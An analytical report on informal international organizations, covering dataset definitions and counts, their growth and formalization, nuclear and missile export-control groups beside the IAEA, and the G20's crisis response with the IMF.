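Researchers can find formal organizations through their treaties, but informal ones have none, so Vabulas and Snidal had to search for them in other ways. They began with the Yearbook of International Organizations, a directory of non-profit international bodies of every kind, and kept the entries that met their three tests on members, expectations and meetings. To avoid depending on one directory, they also checked a database of alliances and lists of global summits, searched diplomatic sources and asked experts.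 They found a few more cases by following references from one body to another, such as from the G7 to the G20, a method similar to snowball sampling.

Vabulas and Snidal count successive groups as one if they cover the same issues, share some members and never existed at the same time, so the G22, the G33 and the G20 have a single entry. They rejected 235 borderline cases according to the article, or 250 according to the codebook, and stopped checking each one as soon as they found a reason to exclude it. A researcher whose definition allows a secretariat therefore can't simply add back the bodies excluded for having one, because some of them may also have a treaty.

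Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their dataset almost certainly omits some bodies. It probably over-represents those that are well established, large, visible online, based in developed countries or mentioned in other organizations' documents. Only three entries date from the nineteenth century. Vabulas and Snidal think this is roughly right, since leaders could rarely meet before modern transport, but old informal arrangements are also the hardest to trace. Small groups that met quietly for a few years and then stopped are the most likely to be missing, which makes informal organizations look more durable than they are.

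### What they work on and who belongs

About 32 per cent of the informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organizations. Another 25 per cent cover broad political questions, compared with 14 per cent of formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal use these figures to challenge the view that international organizations matter only on secondary issues.

The size of the gap depends partly on how organizations are coded. Vabulas and Snidal treat energy as an economic matter, as the Correlates of War project does, so the International Atomic Energy Agency counts as an economic organization despite its nuclear inspections. The Budapest Process, which deals with border management and asylum, counts as a security body. Both classifications widen the gap. Another rule narrows it by placing bodies that handle security along with many other issues in the political category. Combining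 security and politics removes some of these problems, but the gap is still wide, with 57 per cent of informal bodies in the combined category and 18 per cent of formal ones.

Vabulas and Snidal offer secrecy as one explanation, but Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that formal organizations with strong institutional capabilities are especially well suited to handling clandestine information. Vabulas and Snidal answer that states have created many informal bodies to deal with nuclear matters. This shows that states often choose informal bodies, but not that these bodies keep secrets better.

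They also point to the Shanghai Five, in which China, Russia and three Central Asian states settled border disputes and agreed on confidence-building measures. They say the group stayed informal because its members' differences prevented deeper commitments. Yet in 2001 the same five states and Uzbekistan created the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which soon had a charter and a secretariat, so those differences did not rule out a treaty for long.

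Informal bodies have 24 member states on average, compared with 37 for formal organizations. A few very large organizations raise both averages, and typical sizes are closer than these figures suggest. Of the informal bodies, 81 per cent have 40 members or fewer, as do 72 per cent of the formal ones. The countries of the former G8 belong to more informal bodies than any others, with 47 to 59 memberships each. Most smaller and poorer countries belong to between 10 and 20, and some small African, Caribbean and Pacific states belong to as few as five.

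### How long they last

Of the 149 bodies, 130 still existed in some form in 2017, but more than a quarter of those had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both.

| Status in 2017 | Number | Share of all 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Still purely informal | 94 | 63% |
| Gained a treaty | 4 | 3% |
| Gained a permanent secretariat | 21 | 14% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
| Died without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

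Formal organizations seem to die much more often than informal ones. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 178 (34 per cent) of the 528 formal organizations that states created between 1815 and 2015 had died. This is surprising, because a formal organization has a staff with an interest in keeping it going, while the members of an informal body can stop meeting.

Vabulas and Snidal warn that the comparison is unreliable because informal bodies are younger and have had less time to die. The 94 that remain purely informal are 19 years old on average. If every organization, formal or informal, had a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, the share that had died after *t* years would be 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is 17 per cent after 19 years and 33 per cent after 40. The 1 per cent risk and the 40 years are invented, but the calculation shows that a gap of about this size could appear even if informality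 made no difference to survival.

The method of counting deaths also tends to miss deaths among young organizations. When no history records an organization's end, Vabulas and Snidal count it as dead only after ten years without activity. A group that began in 2010 and last met in 2012 could therefore still count as alive in 2017. With a limit of five years, the death rate rises from 13 to 18 per cent. Organizations that became formal also complicate the comparison, since they stopped being informal without dying. Without them, 19 of the remaining 113 organizations died, or 17 per cent. A fair test would compare formal and informal organizations founded in the same years and follow both for the same length of time.

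Still, many informal bodies have lasted longer than their founders expected. The leaders who met at Rambouillet in 1975 intended a single summit, but it became the annual G7. Others have survived by changing their purpose. France, Germany and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to support political reconciliation and later used it to help Poland join the European Union. Relations cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and in 2018 Angela Merkel tried to revive the group to discuss energy, Russia and refugees. A body like this can count as surviving the whole time, even if it achieves very little for years.

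### A broader definition and a larger total

In *Analyzing International Organizations* (2020), Charles Roger and Sam Rowan instead define informality by the founding document. They count as informal any international organization that states founded with a non-binding instrument, even if it has a secretariat. They also include bodies created by parts of government below the political leadership, such as regulators. Their 2020 data contain 217 informal organizations.

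They defend this definition by pointing to how lawyers and governments use the term. A 1991 Canadian law, for example, defines an international organization as one with two or more member states, "whether or not established by treaty". They also found that the Correlates of War project had mistakenly listed as many as 30 informal bodies, including APEC, as formal.

| | Vabulas and Snidal | Roger and Rowan |
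|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Permanent secretariat | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Participants | People who can commit their state politically must attend | Regulators and other agencies are enough |
| Period | 1815–2017 | 1815–2010 |
| Number of bodies | 149 | 217 |
| Average size | Smaller than formal organizations | Similar to formal organizations |

The definition also affects what share of intergovernmental organizations counts as informal. Roger and Rowan (2022), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, which presents their data on the memberships of 195 countries, find that informal bodies make up one-third of the organizations in operation. On the narrower definition, there are 94 purely informal bodies and about 350 surviving formal ones, so the informal share is about a fifth. The Loop's estimate of more than 200 active informal bodies is much closer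 to the count under the broader definition than to the count under the narrower one.

The share of informal bodies that become formal depends on the definition of "formal". Vabulas and Snidal count 36 of 149, including 21 that gained only a secretariat. If a secretariat doesn't make a body formal, the number falls to 15.

These choices also affect other research. Roger and Rowan reran the analyses from three well-known studies that had drawn conclusions about international organizations in general from data on formal ones. In one, Brian Greenhill argued that governments treat their citizens better when they share organizations with states that respect human rights. That argument should apply at least as well to informal bodies, where officials can talk more freely. Roger and Rowan ran each analysis with memberships in formal organizations, informal ones and both together. The results differed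 by type of organization, sometimes in ways that conflicted with the original theories.

Cooper, Parlar Dal and Cannon, who edited a 2022 special issue of *International Politics* on informality, doubt that counts of informal bodies capture what matters. They argue that grouping all these bodies together loses nuance and historical context, and that the research focuses too much on the United States. They regard summits such as the G7, the BRICS and the G20 as the core of informal governance, with the G7 as the original model and the global financial crisis as the main turning point.

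The researchers who built the datasets reply that comparison requires general categories. They accept that the debate has involved too few people from outside the West, but point out that their lists cover every region and that the Concert of Europe was much older than the G7. Rapid growth also began around the end of the Cold War, well before the financial crisis. The timing is fairly clear from the counts, but they can't show which bodies matter most, because the G20 and the Human Security Network each count as one. On this point Cooper and his colleagues have the better argument.

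### Why the number has grown

Manulak and Snidal report in *The Supply of Informal International Governance* that informal organizations increased from 27 in 1990 to over 140, while formal ones increased only from 320 to 340. These figures seem to compare different things, because only 130 of the 149 informal bodies still existed in any form in 2017. The total of over 140 must therefore include some that no longer existed, while 340 is close to the number of formal organizations that still exist. But even counting only the 94 surviving bodies that are purely informal, the number has more than tripled since 1990.

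Manulak and Snidal attribute much of this growth to cheaper travel and communication. In 1866 the US Secretary of State, William Seward, sent a 780-word telegram to France that cost $19,540.50, about three times his annual salary. At such prices, governments saved money by sending most of their business through a few permanent centres such as Geneva and New York. Twenty capitals need 190 connections to deal with one another directly, but only 20 to work through one centre. States placed diplomats at these centres, secretariats supplied technical expertise, and foreign ministries controlled the flow of messages to the rest of government.

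Leaders also used to find it hard to meet. Woodrow Wilson's voyages to Europe after the First World War took nine days each way, while Dwight Eisenhower's flights took about nine hours. Email and video calls later allowed experts in different governments to work together without travelling. Manulak and Snidal argue that leaders can now agree on a direction in an informal organization and leave the details to transgovernmental networks of ministries and agencies. They call this "hierarchy plus networks", because leaders give instructions within their own governments while the officials who carry them out cooperate across borders.

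The dates fit this argument fairly well. Only 13 of the 149 bodies existed before 1970, and six of those were regional groups, mostly in Europe, whose leaders had shorter distances to travel. But technology explains why informal bodies became practical better than it explains why each state chose to use them or not. African states still take part in relatively few, perhaps because, as Vabulas and Snidal suggest, formal organizations can give them technical help and their officials attractive jobs. Video calls can replace some of a secretariat's work as a go-between, but they don't give a small ministry the experts it lacks. Informal meetings can also be expensive. Canada's G8 and G20 summits in 2010 cost more than twice the OECD's annual budget.

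Political deadlock is another reason. *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times* (Morse 2025) describes formal organizations as facing gridlock while informal ones multiply. Biedermann and Stephen, writing in The Loop, give the example of the Ukraine Defence Contact Group, which brings together 57 states and the European Union. It formed in April 2022, after Russia's veto had prevented the UN Security Council from acting against the invasion of Ukraine. Deadlock may explain some recent cases, but much of the growth came in the 1990s, when the great powers were on better terms. Roger's account of growing domestic obstacles to treaties covers more of the period, though only for advanced democracies.

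States may also have needed fewer new formal organizations by then. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) covers formal organizations from 1816 to 2023. It found that the wave of democratization in the 1940s and 1950s coincided with the creation of many new organizations, while the new democracies of the 1970s to 1990s mostly joined existing ones. A slowdown in creating formal organizations therefore does not necessarily mean states had lost interest in them.

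### From the Helsinki conference to the OSCE

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) shows how far an informal body can develop. It began as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together 35 states from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral Europe. Their leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. Over the next 14 years the states sent delegations to long follow-up meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, but set up no permanent office.

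The end of the Cold War gave the conference more to do. In the Charter of Paris of November 1990, the participating states agreed to regular meetings of foreign ministers and created a secretariat in Prague, a conflict prevention centre in Vienna and an office for free elections in Warsaw. In 1992 they added a secretary general and a High Commissioner on National Minorities. At a summit in Budapest in December 1994, they decided to rename the conference the OSCE from the start of 1995.

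Vabulas and Snidal count the OSCE as one of 11 cases in which an informal body gained both a treaty and a secretariat. The OSCE has a secretariat but no founding treaty. The Helsinki Final Act and the Charter of Paris are political documents, and under the Budapest decision the change of name to OSCE altered neither the character of the states' commitments nor the status of the institutions. The participating states adopted a treaty on conciliation and arbitration in 1992, but it set up a separate court for the states that chose to join. In 2007 a group of experts drafted a convention to give the OSCE legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Russia and several other governments also wanted a founding charter, but the participating states did not agree on one.

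By Vabulas and Snidal's own rules, the OSCE therefore belongs among the bodies that gained only a secretariat. So does the Arctic Council, another of their examples. Its members founded it through a declaration in 1996 and opened a permanent secretariat in Norway in 2013. Since 2011 they have signed treaties on matters such as search and rescue, but none that founds the Council itself. Vabulas and Snidal also list the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which is a sounder example because its charter came into force in 2008. Moving the OSCE and the Arctic Council would reduce the cases with both a treaty and a secretariat from 11 to nine, but leave the total of 36 formalized bodies unchanged.

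The OSCE shows that states can delegate authority without a treaty. Its High Commissioner on National Minorities can decide independently to look into tensions involving a minority, which is more discretion than many treaty-based secretariats have. But the OSCE's legal status remains uncertain, and it has had to rely partly on individual countries' laws to protect its staff and let it sign contracts.

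### Why members give informal bodies more authority

Vabulas and Snidal find that full formalization takes more than 20 years on average. The average would be about a decade shorter without the states of the Americas, which took 122 years to turn their informal system into the Organization of American States. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organization that has become informal.

*Informal organizations over time* (2024), a study in the journal *Cooperation and Conflict*, examines why the members of informal bodies delegate more authority as time passes. Research on international organizations more generally suggests a possible answer. *Discovering Cooperation* hypothesizes that organizations with open-ended founding agreements can take on new problems as they arise, and that the extra work creates a demand for delegation. Informal bodies have open-ended purposes by definition, so if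 this is right, many of them should acquire a staff over time. Most of the 149 have not, although many are still young.

Powerful members may keep informal organizations from becoming more formal. Rodriguez Toribio (2022), in *Shades of (in)formality*, used documents and 21 elite interviews to study the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. She measured formality separately for the scope of the rules, monitoring, enforcement, admission of members, decision-making and the unit that coordinates the work. The powerful members made the scope of the rules and the monitoring considerably more formal because these were the most technical parts. They kept the other four less formal because changes to them would have affected who gains and who loses.

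Rodriguez Toribio found that powerful members accepted more formality when the participants' preferences became more or less alike, when the work unexpectedly required technical expertise, and when experience showed that formal procedures worked better. Her evidence comes from a single organization, but it suggests that counting treaties and secretariats will miss much of the change. Members can give an informal body detailed rules and regular monitoring long before they let it make decisions without them.

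## Nuclear and missile export groups beside the International Atomic Energy Agency

States use both a formal agency and several informal groups to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a founding treaty, a permanent staff and inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) have neither a treaty nor a secretariat. Informal bodies deal with security far more often than formal ones do. This field shows which jobs governments keep and which they delegate.

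### What the treaty covers and what it leaves out

The IAEA is a clear example of delegation. Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. By concluding one, a government authorizes inspectors to check its nuclear material for years to come, before anyone knows what they will find.

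The same article allows parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply. The treaty doesn't list this equipment, so the suppliers had to agree on a list themselves. Between 1971 and 1974, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen states held informal meetings in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. The group became known as the Zangger Committee and still maintains a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards.

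In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Suppliers that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty could also take part. The NSG published its guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. The group gives its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the agency circulates on the group's behalf.

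The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) resumed its work because Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had secretly bought industrial goods that the group's list did not cover and used them to make equipment that the list did cover. In 1992 the group therefore added a second list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The treaty's export rule does not apply to these goods or to technology such as reactor designs, as Tropepi told the NPT review conference on behalf of the group's chair (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026).

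There is no equivalent of the IAEA for missiles. The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 1992 its members extended it to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR focuses on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

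### How an informal export rule takes effect

Suppose a company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a foreign buyer who could use it to make parts for uranium centrifuges. Several things have to happen before an informal guideline can stop the sale.

Governments first need a common policy and a list of the goods it applies to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a group of technical experts who advise on which items to add or remove and which specifications are out of date. No one has anything to comply with at this stage, but the list needs precise wording so that two licensing offices will later treat the same machine the same way.

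Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopt changes to its export guidelines by consensus, so each member has a veto. The NSG's chair then asks the International Atomic Energy Agency to publish the new text. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't see who objected or what the others gave up to get agreement.

The guidelines are not binding, so each government next has to put the list into its own law. In the European Union, one regulation does this for all member states. China has issued separate regulations for nuclear and for dual-use exports. Other governments, companies and researchers can check this step fairly easily by comparing the national list with the common one. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also obliges every state to have effective export controls, but does not require them to adopt these groups' lists.

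An exporter applies to its own government for a licence. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) strongly presume against exporting the largest missile systems, but they ban outright only the export of facilities for producing them. For most other items, officials weigh the buyer, the stated use and the risk of diversion. They may also refuse a licence for an unlisted item if they think someone will use it in a weapons programme, under what is called a catch-all control. Neither the MTCR nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides on licences collectively. The exporting government can check its own officials' work, but the other members normally have to trust it or rely on their own intelligence.

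If the government refuses the licence, it notifies the other members. The NSG and the MTCR then follow a "no undercut" rule like the Australia Group's, which requires consultation but does not forbid the sale. This system helps much more with refusals than with approvals, because a government that approves a sale it should have stopped has no refusal to report.

After delivery, IAEA inspectors can check nuclear material and facilities in the buyer's country, but they have no general right to track machine tools through the country's factories. There are no international inspectors for missile technology. The MTCR states that it has "no regime-wide compliance or verification provisions" and that partners with questions consult each other bilaterally.

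### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Export controls can't stop goods from a supplier that does not apply them. In December 2002 a Spanish warship found a freighter flying no flag in the Arabian Sea. The Spanish crew called in an American ship, boarded the freighter and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles bound for Yemen. The cargo broke no law or agreement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. North Korea, Yemen and Cambodia, where the freighter was registered, were all outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the freighter continued its voyage with the missiles on board.

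President George W. Bush announced the PSI five months later. The eleven founders were Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state joins by endorsing a statement of principles, which it can do in a public announcement or a diplomatic note. It then agrees to use its existing powers against suspected shipments, for instance by searching ships in its own waters, closing its airspace to an aircraft or grounding a plane that stops to refuel. It can also let another state board a ship that flies its flag, deciding on each request separately.

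The initiative creates no new legal powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. The United States has therefore signed binding boarding agreements with individual countries, many of which register many foreign-owned ships. It signed the ninth with the Bahamas in 2008 and two more with Caribbean states in 2010. Under these agreements, either side can ask the other to confirm a ship's registration and allow a search. The PSI alone would not have changed the outcome in 2002, because the crews did board the freighter but no law prohibited its cargo. The Security Council has since banned North Korean missile exports.

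SIPRI notes that supporters promoted the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) from the start as "an activity and not an institution". An Operational Experts Group of 21 states coordinates it, and much of its work consists of exercises. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for an exercise that included live operations at sea and a search in port. According to the joint statement (AIDN, *APER Joint Statement*), the exercise was meant to improve how participants share intelligence, make decisions and intercept shipments.

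The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 entries, more than ten times the original number. But endorsement requires little of a state, and some states take part much more than others. Indonesia refused to join in 2006 because it considered the initiative contrary to the law of the sea. Russia had similar legal doubts but joined in 2004. It took part until 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* (2025), and is not on the current list.

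It is hard to say what the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has intercepted. The best-known case is the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003 when German and Italian authorities diverted it to an Italian port. Bush administration officials called this a PSI success and linked it to Libya's decision that December to give up its weapons programmes. Other officials said the operation was separate from the PSI and grew out of intelligence work against the supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

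Vabulas and Snidal credit the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) with significant seizures. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology for 2007 to 2024 consists of meetings, exercises, agreements and new endorsements, and the only ship it records anyone stopping was suspected of breaking Gambia's fishing licence laws. Governments keep real interceptions secret, so a short public record doesn't prove that there were few. But because participants act under their own laws, they might have made even the known seizures without the PSI. It is safer to say that the PSI has given navies, customs officers and lawyers practice in working together.

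### What the supplier groups have achieved

The strongest evidence of the supplier groups' influence is in national law, where countries outside the groups also use their lists. The EU, for example, applies the MTCR's list in all 27 of its member states, including nine that the regime has not admitted. The Australia Group (2026), which does similar work on chemical and biological exports, reports that many non-participants use its lists in their own controls. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would follow its rules, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

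The NSG, an informal group, also raised the standard for nuclear trade. In 1992 its members agreed to supply trigger-list items to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards covered all of that state's nuclear activities. Article III of the NPT had required safeguards only on the exported items and the material they produced. A much larger conference of NPT parties endorsed the stricter policy in 1995. The NSG relied on IAEA inspectors to check that states met the condition.

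The MTCR also helped create a wider arrangement. In 1999, its members began consultations on a code of conduct for ballistic missiles. They then opened the negotiations to all states and ended the regime's formal connection with the text. The resulting Hague Code of Conduct now has 130 subscribing states, almost four times the MTCR's membership, although subscription is voluntary.

There is less evidence that the groups have prevented anyone from acquiring weapons. The NSG reports that almost all the exports its members have refused were for states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This suggests that members aim their controls at the right buyers, but the claim is the group's own and does not show whether those buyers found what they needed elsewhere. Membership also does not guarantee good conduct. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995, yet the Arms Control Association describes the country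 as a continuing source of illicit missile technology. The regime has no procedure for investigating a member, so the United States has responded by sanctioning Russian entities.

### Exclusion and secrecy

A government that wants to join the NSG should be able to supply the goods on the group's lists, or at least have them pass through its territory. Countries that only buy nuclear technology must therefore meet conditions they had no part in setting. In the account that the IAEA circulates, the group acknowledges complaints that it deprives such countries of the benefits of nuclear technology. It replies that most of its participants import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as other importers. This answers the charge of double standards better than the complaint that countries that only buy have no say in the rules.

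The narrow membership was one reason governments set up the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from 1977 to 1980. It brought suppliers and buyers together to study how countries could produce nuclear fuel with less risk of spreading weapons. The IAEA supported the work, and the participants agreed in advance that the results would not commit them. The evaluation let buyers express their views, but suppliers remained free to keep their own export conditions.

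The Missile Technology Control Regime grew from seven members to 35, but SIPRI (2022) found that growth had largely stopped in the early 2000s and that members were deadlocked over new admissions. States can follow the regime's guidelines without joining, but only three had used the official procedure for doing so since its introduction in 2014.

One practical reason for secrecy is the need to protect intelligence, which Vabulas and Snidal emphasize. This explains why members would keep denial notices confidential while publishing their control lists, but it is a weaker reason for concealing disagreements about general rules. The NSG justifies concealing those disagreements by saying that confidentiality makes discussion franker and consensus easier.

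### The exception for India

India has never joined the NPT and keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards, so the NSG's 1992 policy ruled out most nuclear trade with it. After the United States and India announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation in July 2005, the group discussed an exception for three years. In September 2008 it adopted one that let its members sell trigger-list items to India for peaceful use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). India had agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept a stronger inspection agreement for the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

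The exception for India can reasonably be defended because it tied trade to inspections and better Indian export controls. But it gave India access to much of the same trade as countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India had done neither, and the group had formed in response to India's own nuclear test.

Informality made this change easier because the members needed only their own consensus, although the full NPT membership had endorsed the rule in 1995. They added some oversight by requiring one another to report approved transfers to India, which they do not require for ordinary sales. They have not admitted India to the group, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes to India's position outside the NPT. The MTCR admitted India in 2016.

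### Blocked consensus since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement harder in every group Russia belongs to. The clearest case is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a related body that covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off its control lists in 2025. The *Implementation Progress Report 2025* from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, says the MTCR and the NSG have had trouble even choosing a chair, but it does not name the governments responsible.

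| Group | Present membership | Who provides support | Recent condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 governments | Japan's mission in Vienna, with help from the United States and Germany | Still amends its lists; issued no public statement after its 2025 plenary; Argentina chairs until the end of 2026 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 states | The French foreign ministry | Held no plenary in 2025 because of a dispute over the chair |
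| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU | A secretariat in the Australian foreign ministry | Met in June 2026 and updated its lists |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | 116 endorsing states | The governments that host its meetings and exercises | Held a large exercise in December 2025 |

Russia has never belonged to the Australia Group, which criticized it by name at its 2026 plenary and still agreed on technical changes. This suggests that the main obstacle to agreement is a divided membership in which everyone has a veto, rather than informality itself. The experience of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is more mixed. Its members cannot agree on a public statement, but they adopted changes to the control lists after the 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries.

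Governments have started working around the vetoes. Several EU countries put blocked items on their national control lists, and in September 2025 the EU added those items to its common list. This restores control over exports from Europe, but it doesn't bind a supplier that voted against the items or never had a vote. The more often governments do this, the less a company will be able to rely on the export group's list to know what it may sell.

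### What IAEA inspectors can establish

The IAEA also has political disputes. At its General Conference in September 2025, member states failed to adopt their annual resolution on safeguards. The previous year's resolution continued to apply, and inspectors could keep working without a new one because their authority comes from agreements with individual states. An informal group has no staff with standing authority to carry on when its members cannot agree.

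Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors can verify that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it has declared. They compare the state's accounts with what they find at its facilities and send samples to laboratories. These checks would not necessarily reveal a hidden programme. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can accept, gives the agency more information and wider access so it can also look for undeclared material and activities. The EEAS describes the two agreements together as the current standard for verification.

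The supplier groups know which exports their members have refused and can pool intelligence about suspicious buyers, but they can't enter a facility to find out what happened to an export after it arrived. IAEA inspectors can, and they are independent of both buyer and seller, which is one reason proposals for an AI agency so often take the IAEA as their model. The NSG also relies on IAEA inspections. In 2005 it agreed on a procedure for its members to suspend nuclear transfers to a country that breaks its safeguards agreement, and the IAEA determines whether a country has done so. The MTCR has no such agency, so a partner that suspects another of helping a missile programme has to rely on its own intelligence and raise the matter privately.

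## The G20, the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force

Much of the cooperation between governments on finance takes place in bodies that were not established by treaty. The leaders of large economies used the Group of Twenty (G20) to respond to the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering. None of the three can legally bind a state, but all have changed what governments do.

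Only the G20 meets all three criteria for an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO). Its members are states, the European Union and the African Union, represented by their leaders and finance ministers. They state their purpose in communiqués and meet every year without a permanent secretariat. The Basel Committee and the FATF also have no founding treaty, but both have permanent staff, so they are mixed types.

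### What the G20 leaders agreed in London

The G7 created the G20 in 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. President George W. Bush called the first summit of G20 leaders in Washington in late 2008. They agreed on 47 goals, mostly for financial regulation, as Viola recounts in *Orchestration by design* (2015). They met again in London on 2 April 2009 and, in the G20's *London Summit* (2009) statement, promised an additional $1.1 trillion for the world economy.

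| Promise | Amount | Who had to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| More money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend | $500 billion | Governments willing to lend to the Fund |
| New special drawing rights | $250 billion | The IMF's members, by a vote |
| Support for trade finance | $250 billion | Export credit agencies and development banks |
| More lending by development banks | At least $100 billion | The World Bank and its regional counterparts |

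The leaders also expected their national stimulus programmes to reach $5 trillion by the end of 2010. They promised not to raise new trade barriers before then and called on the World Trade Organization to report publicly every quarter on whether they were keeping the promise.

The IMF carried out the part about special drawing rights (SDRs) within five months. SDRs are a reserve asset that a government can exchange for dollars, euros, yen or pounds held by another IMF member. According to the IMF (2009), its executive board backed the new issue in July, its governors approved it on 7 August, and members were due to receive their shares on 28 August. The IMF distributes SDRs in proportion to members' quotas, their stakes in the Fund, so emerging and developing countries received nearly $100 billion, of which the poorest got about $18 billion. The other 60 per cent or so went to richer countries,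 most of which needed it less.

Governments also agreed to provide $235 billion of the $250 billion that the leaders wanted the IMF to have immediately. By November 2009, nine governments had agreed to lend about $185 billion and China had agreed to buy about $50 billion of IMF notes, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *IMF Initiatives to Bolster Funding and Liquidity* (2009). The rest of the promised money was to come from expanding a standing credit arrangement from $50 billion to $550 billion. The nine lenders included Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, which did not belong to the G20.

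The summit's effect on national stimulus programmes is harder to judge. Viola reports that observers generally credit the early coordination with preventing a worse crisis. But governments facing a deep recession had their own reasons to spend, and the $5 trillion total doesn't show how much they would have spent without the G20. The evidence is stronger for the IMF measures, since no government could have issued SDRs or tripled the Fund's resources alone.

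### Why the IMF did what the G20 asked

The G20 leaders steered the IMF by orchestration, without any authority to command it. When the G20 asked the IMF later in 2009 to assess whether G20 members' economic policies were consistent with their shared goals, the IMF described its role as responding to a request that it could accept or decline.

In practice, the IMF had little reason to decline, since the request came from its largest shareholders, who could offer it new resources. Its reputation had suffered badly in the Asian crisis, and Viola argues that the fund kept its central position after 2008 largely because the G20 endorsed and used it.

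The final step still required a change to the IMF's treaty. The G20 leaders' London statement called for urgent ratification of an amendment that would give special drawing rights (SDRs) to countries that had joined the IMF after 1981 and never received any. The amendment needed the approval of three fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, and reached that threshold only after the United States approved it. The leaders' agreement was not legally binding, but it helped bring about the votes that amended the treaty.

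The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, but the other G20 members still reached an agreement, as the Daily Maverick reported. Although they can issue a declaration without the United States, they cannot amend the IMF's treaty without it, because it holds more than 15 per cent of the IMF's votes, enough to block an amendment.

The G20 had less success with bodies that its members did not finance or control. In 2009 the leaders called for a single set of global accounting standards by June 2011, which required two largely private boards, one international and one American, to merge their rules. The boards wrote joint progress reports and said they shared the aim, but the leaders repeatedly extended the deadline. Viola rightly presents the reports as evidence that the boards took the request seriously, but the delays suggest that the G20 could get the boards'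 attention more easily than it could get them to agree.

Leaders could have responded to the crisis by creating a stronger organization. Some economists proposed a World Financial Organization, modelled on the World Trade Organization. Viola argues that governments chose the G20 because they agreed on the need for some regulation but disagreed on how much. The United States and Britain, with the largest financial markets, had the most to lose from a powerful regulator. The G20 let them influence the whole system without accepting an authority above them. Viola concedes that it may also have let them avoid the hardest problems.

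### How it looked from outside the room

States outside the G20 mostly accepted its response to the crisis but objected to what it might do next. In March 2010, 23 of them, including Singapore, Switzerland, Chile and Rwanda, wrote to the UN Secretary-General. In the Global Governance Group's *Strengthening the Framework for G-20 Engagement of Non-Members* (2010), they credited the G20 with acting swiftly to help avert a global depression. They asked it to consult all UN members before its summits and brief them afterwards, to formally include the Secretary-General in its meetings, and to let non-members join ministerial meetings and working groups on issues that concerned them.

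Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was much harsher. In Spiegel Online's *Norway Takes Aim at G-20*, an interview published before the Toronto summit of June 2010, he called the G20 "self-appointed" and one of the greatest setbacks for international cooperation since the Second World War. He accepted that someone had needed to act quickly when the crisis began, but he worried that the G20 would settle matters that belonged to bodies such as the World Health Organization before those bodies' other members had a say. Norway had helped pay for the crisis response as one of the nine governments that agreed to lend to the IMF.

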